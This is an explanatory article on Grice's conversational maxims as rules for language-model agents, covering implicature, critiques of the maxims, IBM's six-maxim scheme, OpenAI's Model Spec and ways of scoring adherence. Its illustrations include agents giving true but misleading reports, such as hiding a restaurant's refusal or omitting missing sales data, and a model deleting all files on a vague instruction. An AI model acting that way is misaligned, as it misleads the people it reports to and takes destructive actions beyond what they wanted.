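# Grice's conversational maxims as rules for language-model agents that work with people

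## Grice's cooperative principle and its four maxims

The conversational maxims are four expectations that people have when they talk for a purpose: that the other party will say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. The philosopher Paul Grice described them in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a paper about conversations between humans, but people now have the same expectations of software. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a table for six on Friday and checks on the booking that afternoon. The agent replies that it has sent the request to the restaurant. The reply is true but useless, because it leaves out that the restaurant answered an hour ago that it was full. The person takes the reply as good news and invites five friends.

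An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) that takes actions or uses tools over several steps on a person's behalf. Its human partner is the person who gives it instructions, works with it and reads its messages. Researchers in language technology have used the maxims both to develop systems and to evaluate them, and Krause and Vossen survey that work in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (2024). A newer project is to turn the maxims into working rules for agents that share a task with a human, and to test whether the task goes better as a result.

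### The principle and the maxims

Grice observes that the remarks in a conversation are connected. The participants recognise a common purpose, or at least a direction they all accept, and at each stage this makes some remarks unsuitable. From this he draws a rough general rule, the cooperative principle, that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose or direction of the conversation requires at the point where they speak. Under this principle he groups more specific maxims into four headings, whose names he takes from Kant. He also matches each heading with something that people expect of each other when they work together without talking.

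- Quantity: be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative than that. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. A cook who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt.
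- Relation: be relevant. Someone who is mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth will be welcome later.
- Manner: be perspicuous, which means clear. Avoid obscure expressions, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. A helper under the bonnet should make plain which part he is fixing and should not take all day over it.

Grice doubts parts of his own list. He suspects that the second half of Quantity, the rule against saying too much, is unnecessary, since saying too much may only waste time and a demand for relevance might already rule it out. But he grants that excess information can also confuse listeners by raising side issues or leading them to look for a point in it. Quality seems to him different from the other maxims, which perhaps apply only once a listener assumes the speaker is truthful. He admits that the maxim of Relation, "Be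 relevant", leaves open questions he finds "exceedingly difficult": what kinds of relevance there are, how relevance shifts during a conversation, and how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. He also wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information as effectively as possible. He calls this too narrow, because people also talk to direct what others do, as they do when they instruct an agent.

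### How a listener works out what a speaker means

Grice needed the maxims to explain how people convey more than they say. He calls what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a car that will not move tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer literally states only where a building is, but the driver concludes that he can probably buy petrol there. On Grice's general pattern, the driver reasons as follows.

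1. The passer-by has said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that he is not cooperating.
3. His remark would be irrelevant to a driver without petrol unless he thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell.
4. He knows that the driver can see this, and he has done nothing to stop the driver from thinking it.
5. So he wants the driver to think that the garage may well be open and have petrol, or is at least willing to let him think so. That is the implicature.

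The driver needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the setting and some background knowledge (garages sell petrol), and each man must be able to assume that the other has all of this. Most people reach the conclusion without conscious steps, and Grice requires only that an argument could replace the intuition.

A speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding that the garage may have closed. A speaker can also say something true while implicating something false. This is a problem for anyone who builds an agent, because checking only whether its statements are true would miss the false implicature. In the restaurant case, the agent said only that it had sent the request. Its human partner had asked how things went, so she assumed the agent would have mentioned a refusal if it knew of one, and she wrongly concluded that there had been none.

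### Violating, opting out, clashing and flouting

A listener who notices that a speaker has failed to follow a maxim must still decide which of Grice's four kinds of failure it is. A speaker may quietly violate a maxim, and is then liable to mislead. The restaurant reply did this, whether or not the agent had anything that counts as an intention. A speaker may also opt out by making it plain that he will not cooperate in the way the maxim requires. Grice's example is "My lips are sealed", and an agent does the same when it openly declines to disclose another customer's booking.

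Sometimes two maxims clash. Suppose A is planning a holiday in France with B, wants to visit a friend on the way, and asks where the friend lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too little information to plan a route, but a more exact answer would have gone beyond B's evidence, so A concludes that B does not know the town.

Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim, which means breaking it so openly that the listener looks for a reason. For example, a philosophy teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises the pupil's English and regular attendance and says nothing else. The teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader infers that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would prefer not to write it down.

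Later papers on AI use these terms more loosely. They mostly call any failure to meet a maxim a violation, intended or not, and some use "flouting" just as broadly. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, count the request "Can you grab that notebook?" as a violation of quantity because the speaker leaves out which notebook she means, though she isn't hiding or hinting at anything. The broad sense of "violation" is practical because an engineer wants to catch the defect whatever its cause. "Flouting" is worth keeping for open, deliberate failures, because a human partner who flouts a maxim is implying something that an agent will miss if it treats the remark as a mistake.

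### Common ground, relevance theory and theory of mind

The driver's inference depended on knowledge that both men had and knew they shared. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground and describe how people add to it. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan's question became part of their common ground once both believed that she had understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. Clark and Brennan read Grice's maxims of quantity and brevity as advice to produce one economical and complete utterance, and they use such cases to argue against it. People often offer a rough utterance and repair it together, because that takes the two of them less work in total. An agent makes this kind of repair when it asks a clarification question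 to settle what its human partner wants before it acts.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who criticized the maxims, developed relevance theory. Saad and colleagues summarize it as the idea that people communicate by conveying what is most relevant to the situation or the goal. A listener who knows the goal can therefore tell which details matter.

Theory of mind is the capacity to recognise that others have beliefs and intentions, which may differ from one's own. An agent needs some equivalent when its human partner asks for a blue key that does not exist. The request makes sense once the agent takes into account her false belief that there is one.

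### From description to rule

Grice wrote the maxims as imperatives, but he meant them to explain what listeners presume, not to teach people how to talk. He thought it a dull but adequate answer that people simply do behave this way, and he hoped to show that it is also reasonable of them. For a time he thought of conversation as a kind of contract, like the understanding between a stranded driver and a stranger who helps him fix the car. He gave this up as a general account because it fits quarrels and letters badly. He proposed instead that anyone who cares about the goals of communication, such as giving information or influencing others, has an interest in conversations that broadly follow the maxims, though he was not certain he could establish even this.

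An engineer, by contrast, restates a maxim as a norm, a rule that she builds into an agent or tells it to apply. But a maxim that accurately describes what listeners presume may not be a good rule for speakers. The LibreTexts textbook page *More about the Cooperative Principle* warns that if people followed the maxims strictly, their conversation might be logical and efficient but neither natural nor easy to follow.

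Before writing *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter had worked on programs that choose a phrase to pick out one object among several. At first they applied the maxim of quantity literally, requiring the phrase to contain the fewest properties that single the object out. Finding that minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case as the number of objects and properties grows. People don't seem to do it either. A speaker may ask for "the red pen" when there is only one pen in the room, because red is easy to look for. Dale and Reiter concluded that the maxims describe, after the fact, what a speaker with goals does anyway. In their view, if a program has a list of things to convey and looks only for words that convey them, what it says will be true, relevant and sufficiently informative without a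 separate rule. They thought parts of the maxim of manner, such as avoiding ambiguity, were the most likely candidates for an explicit check.

Dale and Reiter's argument suits the systems they had. They made it only for phrases that pick out objects, and their kind of program starts with a set of goals, which a language model does not have in any comparable form. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) report that the language models of their time padded answers, invented facts, and guessed when it would have been better to ask a question. The mechanism had not produced cooperative behaviour by itself, which is a fair reason to try rules. Only Dale and Reiter's advice still applies, which is to judge each element of a message by whether it serves some purpose and not to aim for the shortest possible wording.

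### Objections to the maxims

Frederking (1996), whom Miehling and colleagues cite, found the maxims too vague to be useful. According to Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, Kroch had already argued in 1972 that the terms were so loose that one could derive almost any proposition as an implicature of almost any other. She writes that linguists did not refute him, but took Grice's lecture notes as the basis for a theory and began building formal versions.

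Builders of agents can define what counts as "enough" information for a single task. Saad and colleagues use a grid game in which locked doors stand between a player and a gem. If two red doors block the way, the player needs two red keys, and a request that doesn't say how many is incomplete. That standard is specific to the game and can't be applied to a task like drafting a letter. Grice's wording also has a problem that can easily carry over into rules based on it. He asks for as much information as "is required", but *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* argues that this phrase already depends on relevance, so quantity and relation seem to define each other. The paper proposes rewording the principles.

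A second criticism comes from fieldwork. Keenan (1976), in *The universality of conversational postulates*, compared Grice's account with conversation in Malagasy, the language of Madagascar. If someone asks a Malagasy speaker where his mother is, he may answer that she is either in the house or at the market, and listeners do not usually conclude that this is all he knows. New information carries prestige, and people are reluctant to share it. Prince, who quotes the example, replies that regularly violating a maxim does not show that the maxim is absent. Withholding information can earn the speaker prestige only if the listener notices that he could have said more.

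That seems right as a defence of the maxim as a tool of interpretation, but it helps an engineer less. A vague answer means "I do not know" in Grice's French holiday example and something closer to "I would rather not say" in Keenan's, so an agent that always draws the same inference will get one of them wrong. Senft (2008) goes further than Keenan. After fifteen months of fieldwork on the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea, he judged the maxims of quality and manner more or less irrelevant there. The strongest form of this claim is hard to accept because, as Prince had pointed out, a community with no expectation of truth could not learn anything through talk. Still, Senft's findings should discourage designers and others from applying one culture's standard of plain speech to everyone.

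Miehling and colleagues report that Harris (1995) doubted that the maxims apply to unequal encounters in which the parties' goals may conflict. The student–teacher dialogues in *Pragmatic cooperation revisited* partly support this doubt, since speakers there may prefer not to cooperate. Grice partly answers the objection by requiring only a common immediate aim. Two people can mend a car together even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. An agent and its human partner usually share an immediate aim, even if they are not equals. Miehling and colleagues accept that conversation between humans and AI is cooperative but not symmetric. They still apply the same maxims to both parties, including two of their own, because they expect shared standards to make each side more predictable to the other. Grice's answer is weakest when aims diverge within the task itself, for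 example when a shop's agent helps a customer choose and the shop wants her to spend more.

### The agent as listener and as speaker

The maxims apply to an agent both when it speaks to a person and when it listens. As a listener, it can use them to judge whether it can act on an instruction. Saad and colleagues match each maxim with one kind of unclear instruction. A request that lacks a necessary detail is incomplete (quantity), one that rests on incorrect information is invalid (quality), one with no bearing on the task is irrelevant (relation), and one that allows two or more readings is ambiguous (manner). The agent can then infer what the person meant or ask. Formal accounts of this choice distinguish a literal listener, who takes words at face value, from a pragmatic listener, who also reasons about why the speaker chose them.

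The maxims apply to the agent as a speaker when it writes questions, progress updates and reports. Much of the difficulty comes from what the agent has seen and the human has not. After running twenty commands, an agent has error messages, file lists and notes to itself that are not part of the common ground. The human will not follow a message that assumes she has read them, and she may be misled by a clear message that omits the one line that matters. An agent that listens poorly does the wrong thing, but even an agent that did the right thing can still leave the human to act on a false belief if it reports the work poorly.

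Developers can give an agent a norm to apply in either role through its prompt or through training. The simplest method is to state the rule in plain words in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A prompt can also contain worked examples, each pairing an input with a good response for the model to imitate (Saad and colleagues use fourteen). It can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, so that the model writes out its grounds before it replies, for example that an instruction is invalid because there is no green key on the grid. Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using examples that people have labelled, and preference training adjusts them to favour answers that people prefer.

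Preference training can also conflict with the maxims. Miehling and colleagues report that when Google's model LaMDA answered "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, human labellers often gave it negative feedback, although the answer was accurate for a program with no favourite island. They think such training encourages models always to answer, even when asking for clarification would lead to a better answer. An instruction in the prompt to follow a maxim may therefore have to overcome a tendency the model learned in training.

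## Rewriting the maxims as requirements on an AI system

Grice stated one of his maxims in two words, "Be relevant." In a prompt, those words give a model very little guidance, so anyone who wants an agent to apply the maxim must spell out what it requires. Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research did this for all four of Grice's maxims and added two more.

### From two words to thirteen requirements

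Under their version of relevance, a response should directly and helpfully address what the other person said and stay on the current topic without shifting unnaturally. They illustrate this with a user who asks what it costs to own a home, gets a general answer, and then writes that he meant tax. A reply about down payments and closing costs misinterprets his clarification. A reply about the merits of a land value tax is about tax but doesn't address his question about owning a home. In the reply they approve, the assistant asks whether he means the tax on buying a home or property tax.

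They define the topic as whatever both parties recognise as the current focus, so the subject can change as long as both recognise the change. This deals with one of the questions Grice left open. They also reason that a speaker who is unsure what the other person meant cannot address that person's needs, so the rule implicitly requires a clarification question in cases like the one about tax.

Some of the vagueness remains. Their full wording says that a response should "directly and relevantly" address the other person, but "relevantly" is the word that needed explaining. Much of the explanation comes from examples instead. When they had language models label conversations, they gave the models two sample replies that met each requirement and two that did not. Someone writing a prompt for an agent would probably need to include such examples too.

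The other maxims divide in a similar way.

| Maxim | What a response should do |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Give a sufficient amount of information. Leave out unnecessary details. |
| Quality | State facts, with adequate evidence whenever possible. Reflect what the speaker knows to be true. |
| Relevance | Address the other person's statements directly and helpfully. Keep to the current topic. |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous and well organised. Use language that suits the recipient's level of understanding. |
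| Benevolence | Avoid insensitivity, rudeness and harm. Do not engage with or endorse harmful or unethical requests. |
| Transparency | Make clear any limits in the speaker's expertise, evidence, experience or context. Make clear which actions the speaker can and cannot perform. Be open about any unwillingness to discuss a subject or heed relevant advice. |

Whether information is "sufficient" or "unnecessary" is still a matter of judgement, which Miehling and colleagues base on what the conversation has revealed so far. Suppose a user asks how much it snows in New York in winter and then mentions a trip in December. The average snowfall for December would answer the question. "You might see some snow" would now be too little information, and a paragraph that includes the city's snow-removal budget would be too much. How much an agent should say therefore changes during a task, as its human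 partner reveals more about what she needs the information for.

The maxims of quantity and manner are easy to confuse. Quantity concerns the information in a message, and manner concerns how the message conveys it. A message can be well organised but leave out the fact its reader needs, as the reply about the restaurant booking did. It can also include every necessary fact in an order that is too hard to follow.

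Miehling and colleagues split quality into truthfulness, which means that a response matches the facts, and honesty, which means that it matches what the speaker believes. Evans and colleagues (2021) had argued that AI systems should be judged on truthfulness alone, because a standard of honesty seems to presuppose that the system has beliefs. Miehling and colleagues require both because, they argue, later research found internal states in language models that amount to a type of belief. Requiring honesty makes the rule harder to check, because testing for it generally takes some estimate of what is going on inside the model, while anyone who knows the facts can test a response for truthfulness. Miehling and colleagues left honesty out of their labelling experiment because it was so complicated to evaluate.

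### The two additions

Miehling and colleagues add a maxim of benevolence for two reasons. Developers largely controlled what older dialogue systems could say, but a language model's output is mostly uncontrolled, and some users try to extract dangerous knowledge from it. Earlier research also links politeness to trust. In their example, a user asks how to make fireworks at home and persists after a warning. They consider a sarcastic refusal rude and a set of instructions dangerous, and they approve of a polite refusal that suggests going to a public display.

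They added transparency because models rarely admit to not knowing something. They also want to stop models from implying that they can do things they can't. A model asked for news of a climate summit held after its training ended might invent an agreement, promise to attend the next briefing, or change the subject without explanation. Each reply breaks a different part of the maxim.

Transparency overlaps with Grice's existing maxims. Inventing an agreement breaks his rule against saying things without adequate evidence, and he called openly declining to discuss a subject "opting out". The statement about capabilities is new, and it matters more for agents than it did for the chatbots of 2024. If an agent tells its human partner that it will monitor her booking, she will stop checking, even though the agent may not run again until she writes to it. Miehling and colleagues expected the content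 of the rule to change as models gained memory and web access, and they worded it so that only its application would have to change.

They offer the six maxims as dimensions for analysing conversations, not as a list of design goals. They do not claim that a good conversation satisfies all six, since some matter less, or not at all, in some settings. They also warn that the scheme is based on a Western view of good conversation. But they call the maxims "prescriptive" and plan, among other things, to turn them into directives for aligning models. Anyone who does that has to decide what the agent should do when it cannot satisfy two maxims at once, which an analyst can leave open.

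### What designers and users made of the maxims

Maxims can be built into the interface as well as into rules on wording, and Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to do this in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*. At KAIST, a university in South Korea, they ran four online workshops of about two hours with 10 participants. Each workshop included a communication expert, an interface designer and a frequent user of language models; the two communication experts each attended twice. The users had submitted real conversations about tasks such as academic writing and curriculum design. Each group went through one conversation turn by turn, noted where the model fell short of a maxim, and proposed remedies.

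The workshops produced 102 design ideas. Two of the researchers sorted them and found that the participants had extended each maxim to fit a conversation with a machine.

- Quantity came to include the user's cognitive load, meaning the mental effort a reply demands. Participants wanted a summary first, with more detail for those who look for it.
- Quality came to include trust. A user should be able to see easily that an answer is accurate and how the model reached it.
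- Relation grew from the immediate question to the user's wider context, including goals that change over the conversation.
- Manner became largely a matter of format, such as bullet points for one task and code for another.

Kim and colleagues derived nine design considerations from the same ideas and assigned them to three stages of an interaction. While the user explains her goal, the model should show how it would break the task into steps and let her set its role and the type of response she wants. While the model produces its output, it should explain its reasoning, highlight what she should look at (for example, the parts it changed), arrange the output in levels, and ask for more context where something is ambiguous. When she assesses the result, she should be able to correct it in detail and connect the model with her ongoing work without interruption. The ninth consideration, which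 they place at both the beginning and the end, is that she should be able to see and manage what the model remembers.

Several of these proposals let the user decide what counts as "enough" instead of defining it. That is sensible when she knows what she needs, but it helps less when the agent knows something she has no reason to ask about, as with the full restaurant.

All of this is design opinion. Kim and colleagues say they have not evaluated the nine considerations, so there is no evidence yet that any of them improves work on a task. The few participants were mostly in their twenties, and all used language models at least four times a week. They had just heard a presentation on Grice, and partway through the workshops they saw examples of features from existing systems. The workshops show how informed users interpret the maxims when asked to, which is useful for generating ideas but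 not for determining which ones a developer should adopt.

### Priority and the chain of command

Panfili and colleagues (2021) analysed people's interactions with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and argued for a fifth maxim, priority, to reflect the "inherent power difference between humans and AIs". Miehling and colleagues cite this work, but the IBM scheme has no such maxim. A company that sells an AI system still has to decide whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

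OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions in the *Model Spec*, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI calls this the chain of command.

- Root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation, mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or to direct physical harm.
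- System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from the customer who builds an application on the model.
- User: instructions from the person who uses the application.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI also writes its own default rules into the lower levels. Most of its rules on communication are such defaults, and they overlap heavily with Grice's maxims. For quantity, the first draft, from May 2024, had the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. This combines Grice's two rules of quantity and adds a practical limit. For quality, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition had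 a rule against lying at user level and a rule to express uncertainty one level lower, as a guideline. Grice put both concerns under one maxim, but OpenAI made the rule on uncertainty easier to override.

OpenAI's guidance on relation is more concrete than Grice's. When it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the earlier context still matters, if plausible, and to consider cues such as the time between messages. It illustrates the need to ask questions with the example of a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further principle, from September 2025, that agents acting in the world should minimize irreversible actions and disclose them.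 Grice has no equivalent, since his speakers only talk. The latest update, of 18 August 2026, clarifies how a model should treat false premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which closely matches the IBM maxim of transparency.

The *Model Spec* describes a target that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully meet. In its release notes, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that an updated model more reliably put the most important information first, and in May that another gave fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. In March it reported cutting "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Models often use caveats to express uncertainty, so the value of that change depends on how well the model can tell which caveats are unnecessary. Miehling and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with stock phrases that remind users they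 are talking to an AI, which serve transparency but frustrate people who want a straight answer.

### A short update and a doubtful result

Suppose an online shop owner asks an agent to compare a new checkout page with the old one, and tells it to keep its updates to one sentence. After a week, the records show 8% more sales on the new page, but two days of records for the old page are missing, so the difference may not be real. The agent could write, "The records show 8% more sales on the new page." That is short and literally true, and the owner will probably switch to the new page because of it.

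When the demands for evidence and detail clash, Grice favours evidence. In his French holiday example, B names only the region. An agent that followed B would write that the new page may be selling better. This is honest and brief, but the owner cannot tell from it how serious the doubt is or what caused it.

Under the IBM scheme, the 8% message fails because it omits information the owner needs, overstates the evidence, and conceals a limit on what the agent knows. A full account of the missing records would also fail, because it would include unnecessary detail. This diagnosis is useful, but Miehling and colleagues do not rank their maxims, so an agent that cannot satisfy all of them cannot use the scheme to decide which to violate. Counting violations would not help much, since one serious omission can matter more than three minor faults of style.

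The KAIST workshops point to a layout that could solve this, with a one-line summary on top and expandable details below. It works only if the summary includes the doubt, because an owner who never expands the details would otherwise be no better off than before. The participants' reading of the maxim of quality also suggests putting the doubt on top, since they wanted users to see easily how far they can rely on an answer.

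OpenAI wants a model to follow both the wording and the underlying intent of every applicable instruction, so the agent should first look for a message that stays within the length limit and still conveys the doubt. It could write, "Sales look 8% higher on the new page, but two days of records for the old page are missing." The owner asked for one sentence to save time, and nothing suggests that she wanted to be misled.

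The ranking matters when the rules cannot be reconciled. Suppose the company that built the agent has told it to report figures without caveats. A developer's instruction overrides a guideline, so under the levels of February 2025 the agent would stop expressing uncertainty. The outcome is less clear if the bare figure counts as a lie. The rule against lying stood at user level, so a developer can override it only explicitly, and an instruction to leave out caveats is not plainly an instruction to deceive. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI also commits to never letting customization override anything above guideline level. A preference for short answers could therefore remove a caveat there but could not permit a lie. Much depends on whether a misleading omission counts as a lie or only as a failure to mention uncertainty, and the ranking alone does not determine which it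 is.

When two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. That default makes sense when the action is deleting files or sending money, but it would be a poor way to resolve conflicts between rules of communication, because an owner who hears nothing about missing records will assume that the records are complete.

Instead of ranking the rules, developers can write the exception into the rule itself, as in "Keep updates to one sentence, unless that would leave out a reason to doubt the result." This is easier to apply than a ranking, and it gives up only as much brevity as the case requires. But developers have to foresee the conflict, and a long list of exceptions brings back the vagueness that the rewriting was supposed to remove. OpenAI uses both methods, ranking its rules and treating its more specific instructions as templates for balancing goals whose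 relative importance is hard to state in general. For an agent with a narrow job, it is probably better to start with written exceptions, because its developers can list most of the conflicts that will come up.

### Whether benevolence is a rule of conversation

Grice recognized that people also follow social and moral maxims when they talk, such as "Be polite", and that these can give rise to implicatures too. He left them off his list because he wanted only maxims specially connected with the purposes of talk. The part of benevolence that concerns rudeness arguably belongs with Grice's maxims, because a sarcastic reply can make a human partner stop asking questions, and the two then lose common ground.

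Grice's maxims cover how a speaker should serve a purpose that both parties accept, whereas a rule for refusing harmful requests limits which purposes an agent should accept. A recipe for fireworks can satisfy the maxims by being true, relevant, clear and exactly as long as the reader needs, but the objection is to helping with the act at all.

Combining the two kinds of rule also creates a practical problem. One of the models that Miehling and colleagues tested marked an answer about cutting a car engine's wires as off topic, giving the possible harm as its reason, although the user had asked about exactly that. An agent that makes this mistake might tell its human partner that her request is unclear when it is actually refusing, and she would then rephrase a request that was already clear.

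OpenAI separates its prohibitions on serious harm, which sit at root level, from most of its rules on communication, which are defaults that users and developers can adjust. This seems the better arrangement for an agent, because a user can ask for shorter messages or blunter language without changing what the agent will help with. The conversational part of a refusal is saying openly that the agent is refusing, which the maxim of transparency already requires.

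## Recognising and scoring violations of the maxims

Researchers have measured adherence to the maxims in four ways. They ask people to label replies, or they use a language model, called an LLM judge, to label them. In forced-choice tests, they compare how a model rates a good answer and a bad one. They also measure things that are easier to measure and should go along with adherence, such as the length of a reply or the success of the task.

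### One reply, two raters

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent, "Can I still return the jacket I ordered in March?" The agent replies, "You can return most items within 30 days of delivery." The agent has read the shop's records, which show that the jacket arrived on 10 March and that the ordinary returns policy covers it. Today is 2 April. Two careful raters who have seen the records might score the reply like this.

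| Maxim | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Violated. The agent knew the delivery date and left out the deadline. | Met. The customer can work out the answer from the 30-day rule. |
| Quality | Met. The policy is as stated. | Met. The policy is as stated. |
| Relation | Met. She asked about returns and the reply is about returns. | Violated. She asked about one jacket and got a general rule. |
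| Manner | Met. The sentence is short and plain. | Violated. "Most items" leaves it unclear whether the jacket counts. |

The raters agree only on quality, yet both would probably make the same correction: "Yes, you can return it until 9 April." They noticed the same defect but recorded it under different maxims. A scoring guide can tell raters to record each defect once, under the maxim it violates most seriously, or under every maxim it violates. Either rule works, but counts made under one can't be compared with counts made under the other.

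The result also depends on what the raters can see. Suppose the records showed that the jacket was a clearance item, which the shop does not take back. The reply would still be literally true, but the customer would probably send the jacket off and have it refused. A rater who saw only the conversation could not know this. Human labels are also slow to collect, and the raters are often the researchers themselves, as in the grid-game study by Saad and colleagues.

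### Agreement beyond chance

If two raters often disagree, a score may reflect who did the scoring more than what the agent wrote. The obvious check is to have both label the same replies and count how often they agree. That percentage can mislead, because raters who give nearly everything the same label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

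Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged the same share of replies but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters check 20 replies for violations of the maxim of quantity. Each flags 10, and they give the same label to 16 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.8. By chance, both would flag a reply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and both would pass it equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

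Now suppose the two raters check the same 20 replies for manner, where violations are rare. Each flags two different replies, so they agree on the 16 that neither flagged. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. Raw agreement is 80% in both cases, but in the second the raters did not agree on any violations.

Kappa is also unstable when violations are rare. If the raters had flagged one reply in common, kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 0.44. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) consider kappa unreliable for such unbalanced labels and do not use it for the maxims. When they had people check a model's sorting of questions by topic, agreement was 96% but kappa was only 0.59. It is safest to publish the counts (both flagged, neither flagged, only one flagged), since readers can calculate any measure from them.

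### Forced choice between two answers

A forced-choice test avoids disputes between raters by fixing the right answer in advance. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapts one that Surian and colleagues designed for children in 1996. Each item has a question and two answers, one of which violates a maxim. In one item, the question is "How do you prefer your tea?" and the answers are "With milk" and "In a cup." The items cover the two maxims of quantity separately, along with quality, relation and politeness, but they omit manner.

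The researchers started from the 25 original conversations, had GPT-4 write more, and corrected the results by hand until they had 375. They then made six versions of each, with different names for the speakers, for a total of 2,250 dialogues. Many of the 375 differ only in how they word the question, so the 2,250 dialogues contain about 125 different pairs of answers, or 25 for each maxim.

A program gives the model the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, rather than asking it which answer is better. The model passes the item if the compliant answer gets the higher score. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these probabilities would favour short answers. Askari and colleagues therefore add up the logarithms of the probabilities and divide by the number of tokens.

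This adjustment can change the result. Suppose a model gives the two words of "With milk" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the three words of "In a cup" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.02 and 0.01, so the compliant answer, "With milk", scores higher. The average logarithms are about −1.96 and −1.54, so after the adjustment "In a cup" scores higher and the model fails the item.

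Askari and colleagues tested eight small models and a larger one, OLMo-1B. Four of the small models were trained on at most 10 million tokens and four on at most 100 million, while OLMo-1B was trained on 3 trillion. The table shows the percentage of items each model passed, where guessing would give 50. The last row shows the results of eight children from the 1996 study, who were between six and seven years old on average.

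| Model | Enough information | Nothing redundant | Quality | Relation | Politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10M | 59 | 59 | 61 | 66 | 80 | 65 |
| Baby Llama, 10M | 56 | 49 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 62 |
| LTG-BERT, 10M | 45 | 45 | 76 | 58 | 46 | 54 |
| RoBERTa, 10M | 33 | 36 | 64 | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| GPT-2, 100M | 60 | 68 | 76 | 72 | 76 | 70 |
| Baby Llama, 100M | 55 | 64 | 75 | 67 | 70 | 66 |
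| LTG-BERT, 100M | 64 | 57 | 79 | 74 | 52 | 65 |
| RoBERTa, 100M | 51 | 47 | 67 | 68 | 59 | 58 |
| OLMo-1B | 76 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 67 | 79 |
| Children | 58 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 86 |

For the small models, quantity was the hardest maxim and quality, on average, the easiest. More training data helped most with quantity. OLMo-1B scored higher than the children on both parts of the quantity maxim and lower on everything else. It also scored lower than four of the small models on politeness, although Askari and colleagues mention only one of the four in their text.

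The smaller RoBERTa model passed only 33% of the items on giving enough information, so it preferred the violating answer about two times in three. Choosing at random should score about 50%, which suggests that something other than the maxim influenced its choices. Askari and colleagues suspect that the model favoured common phrases, since "in a cup" may occur more often in the training data than "with milk".

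The comparison with children is loose. The children listened to recorded puppets and picked out the one that gave the silly answer. There were five conversations per maxim, and each of the children's percentages comes from only 40 responses.

The test items also measure less than the column labels suggest. The quality test counts "I live in London" as truthful and "I live on the moon" as a violation, but the London answer could also be false, so the model only has to detect implausibility. The politeness test prefers "It's pretty" to "I hate it" as an answer to "Do you like my dress?", but "It's pretty" breaks the maxim of quality if the speaker hates the dress. Among the four smallest models, the scores for relation and politeness were also almost perfectly correlated (0.999). Four models are very few for a correlation, but this is a reason to doubt that the two columns measure separate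 skills.

Forced-choice testing takes few resources, gives exact scores, and suits models too small to follow instructions. It can't reveal violations that nobody thought to write down, and its short dialogues lack the context that often decides whether an answer is informative. For example, "He wears clothes" is normally a redundant description of a friend, but it is informative if everyone else in the room is naked.

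### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives a reply, the conversation before it and a written rule, and returns a label, usually with an explanation. It can label more replies than people could read. In 2024 Miehling and colleagues tested whether the models of the time understood the team's 13 requirements well enough to do this. They had three openly available models (two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral) label 1,000 conversations from a public Anthropic collection on every requirement except honesty. Each model labelled every conversation five times, with different worked examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers labelled 50 of the conversations by hand for comparison.

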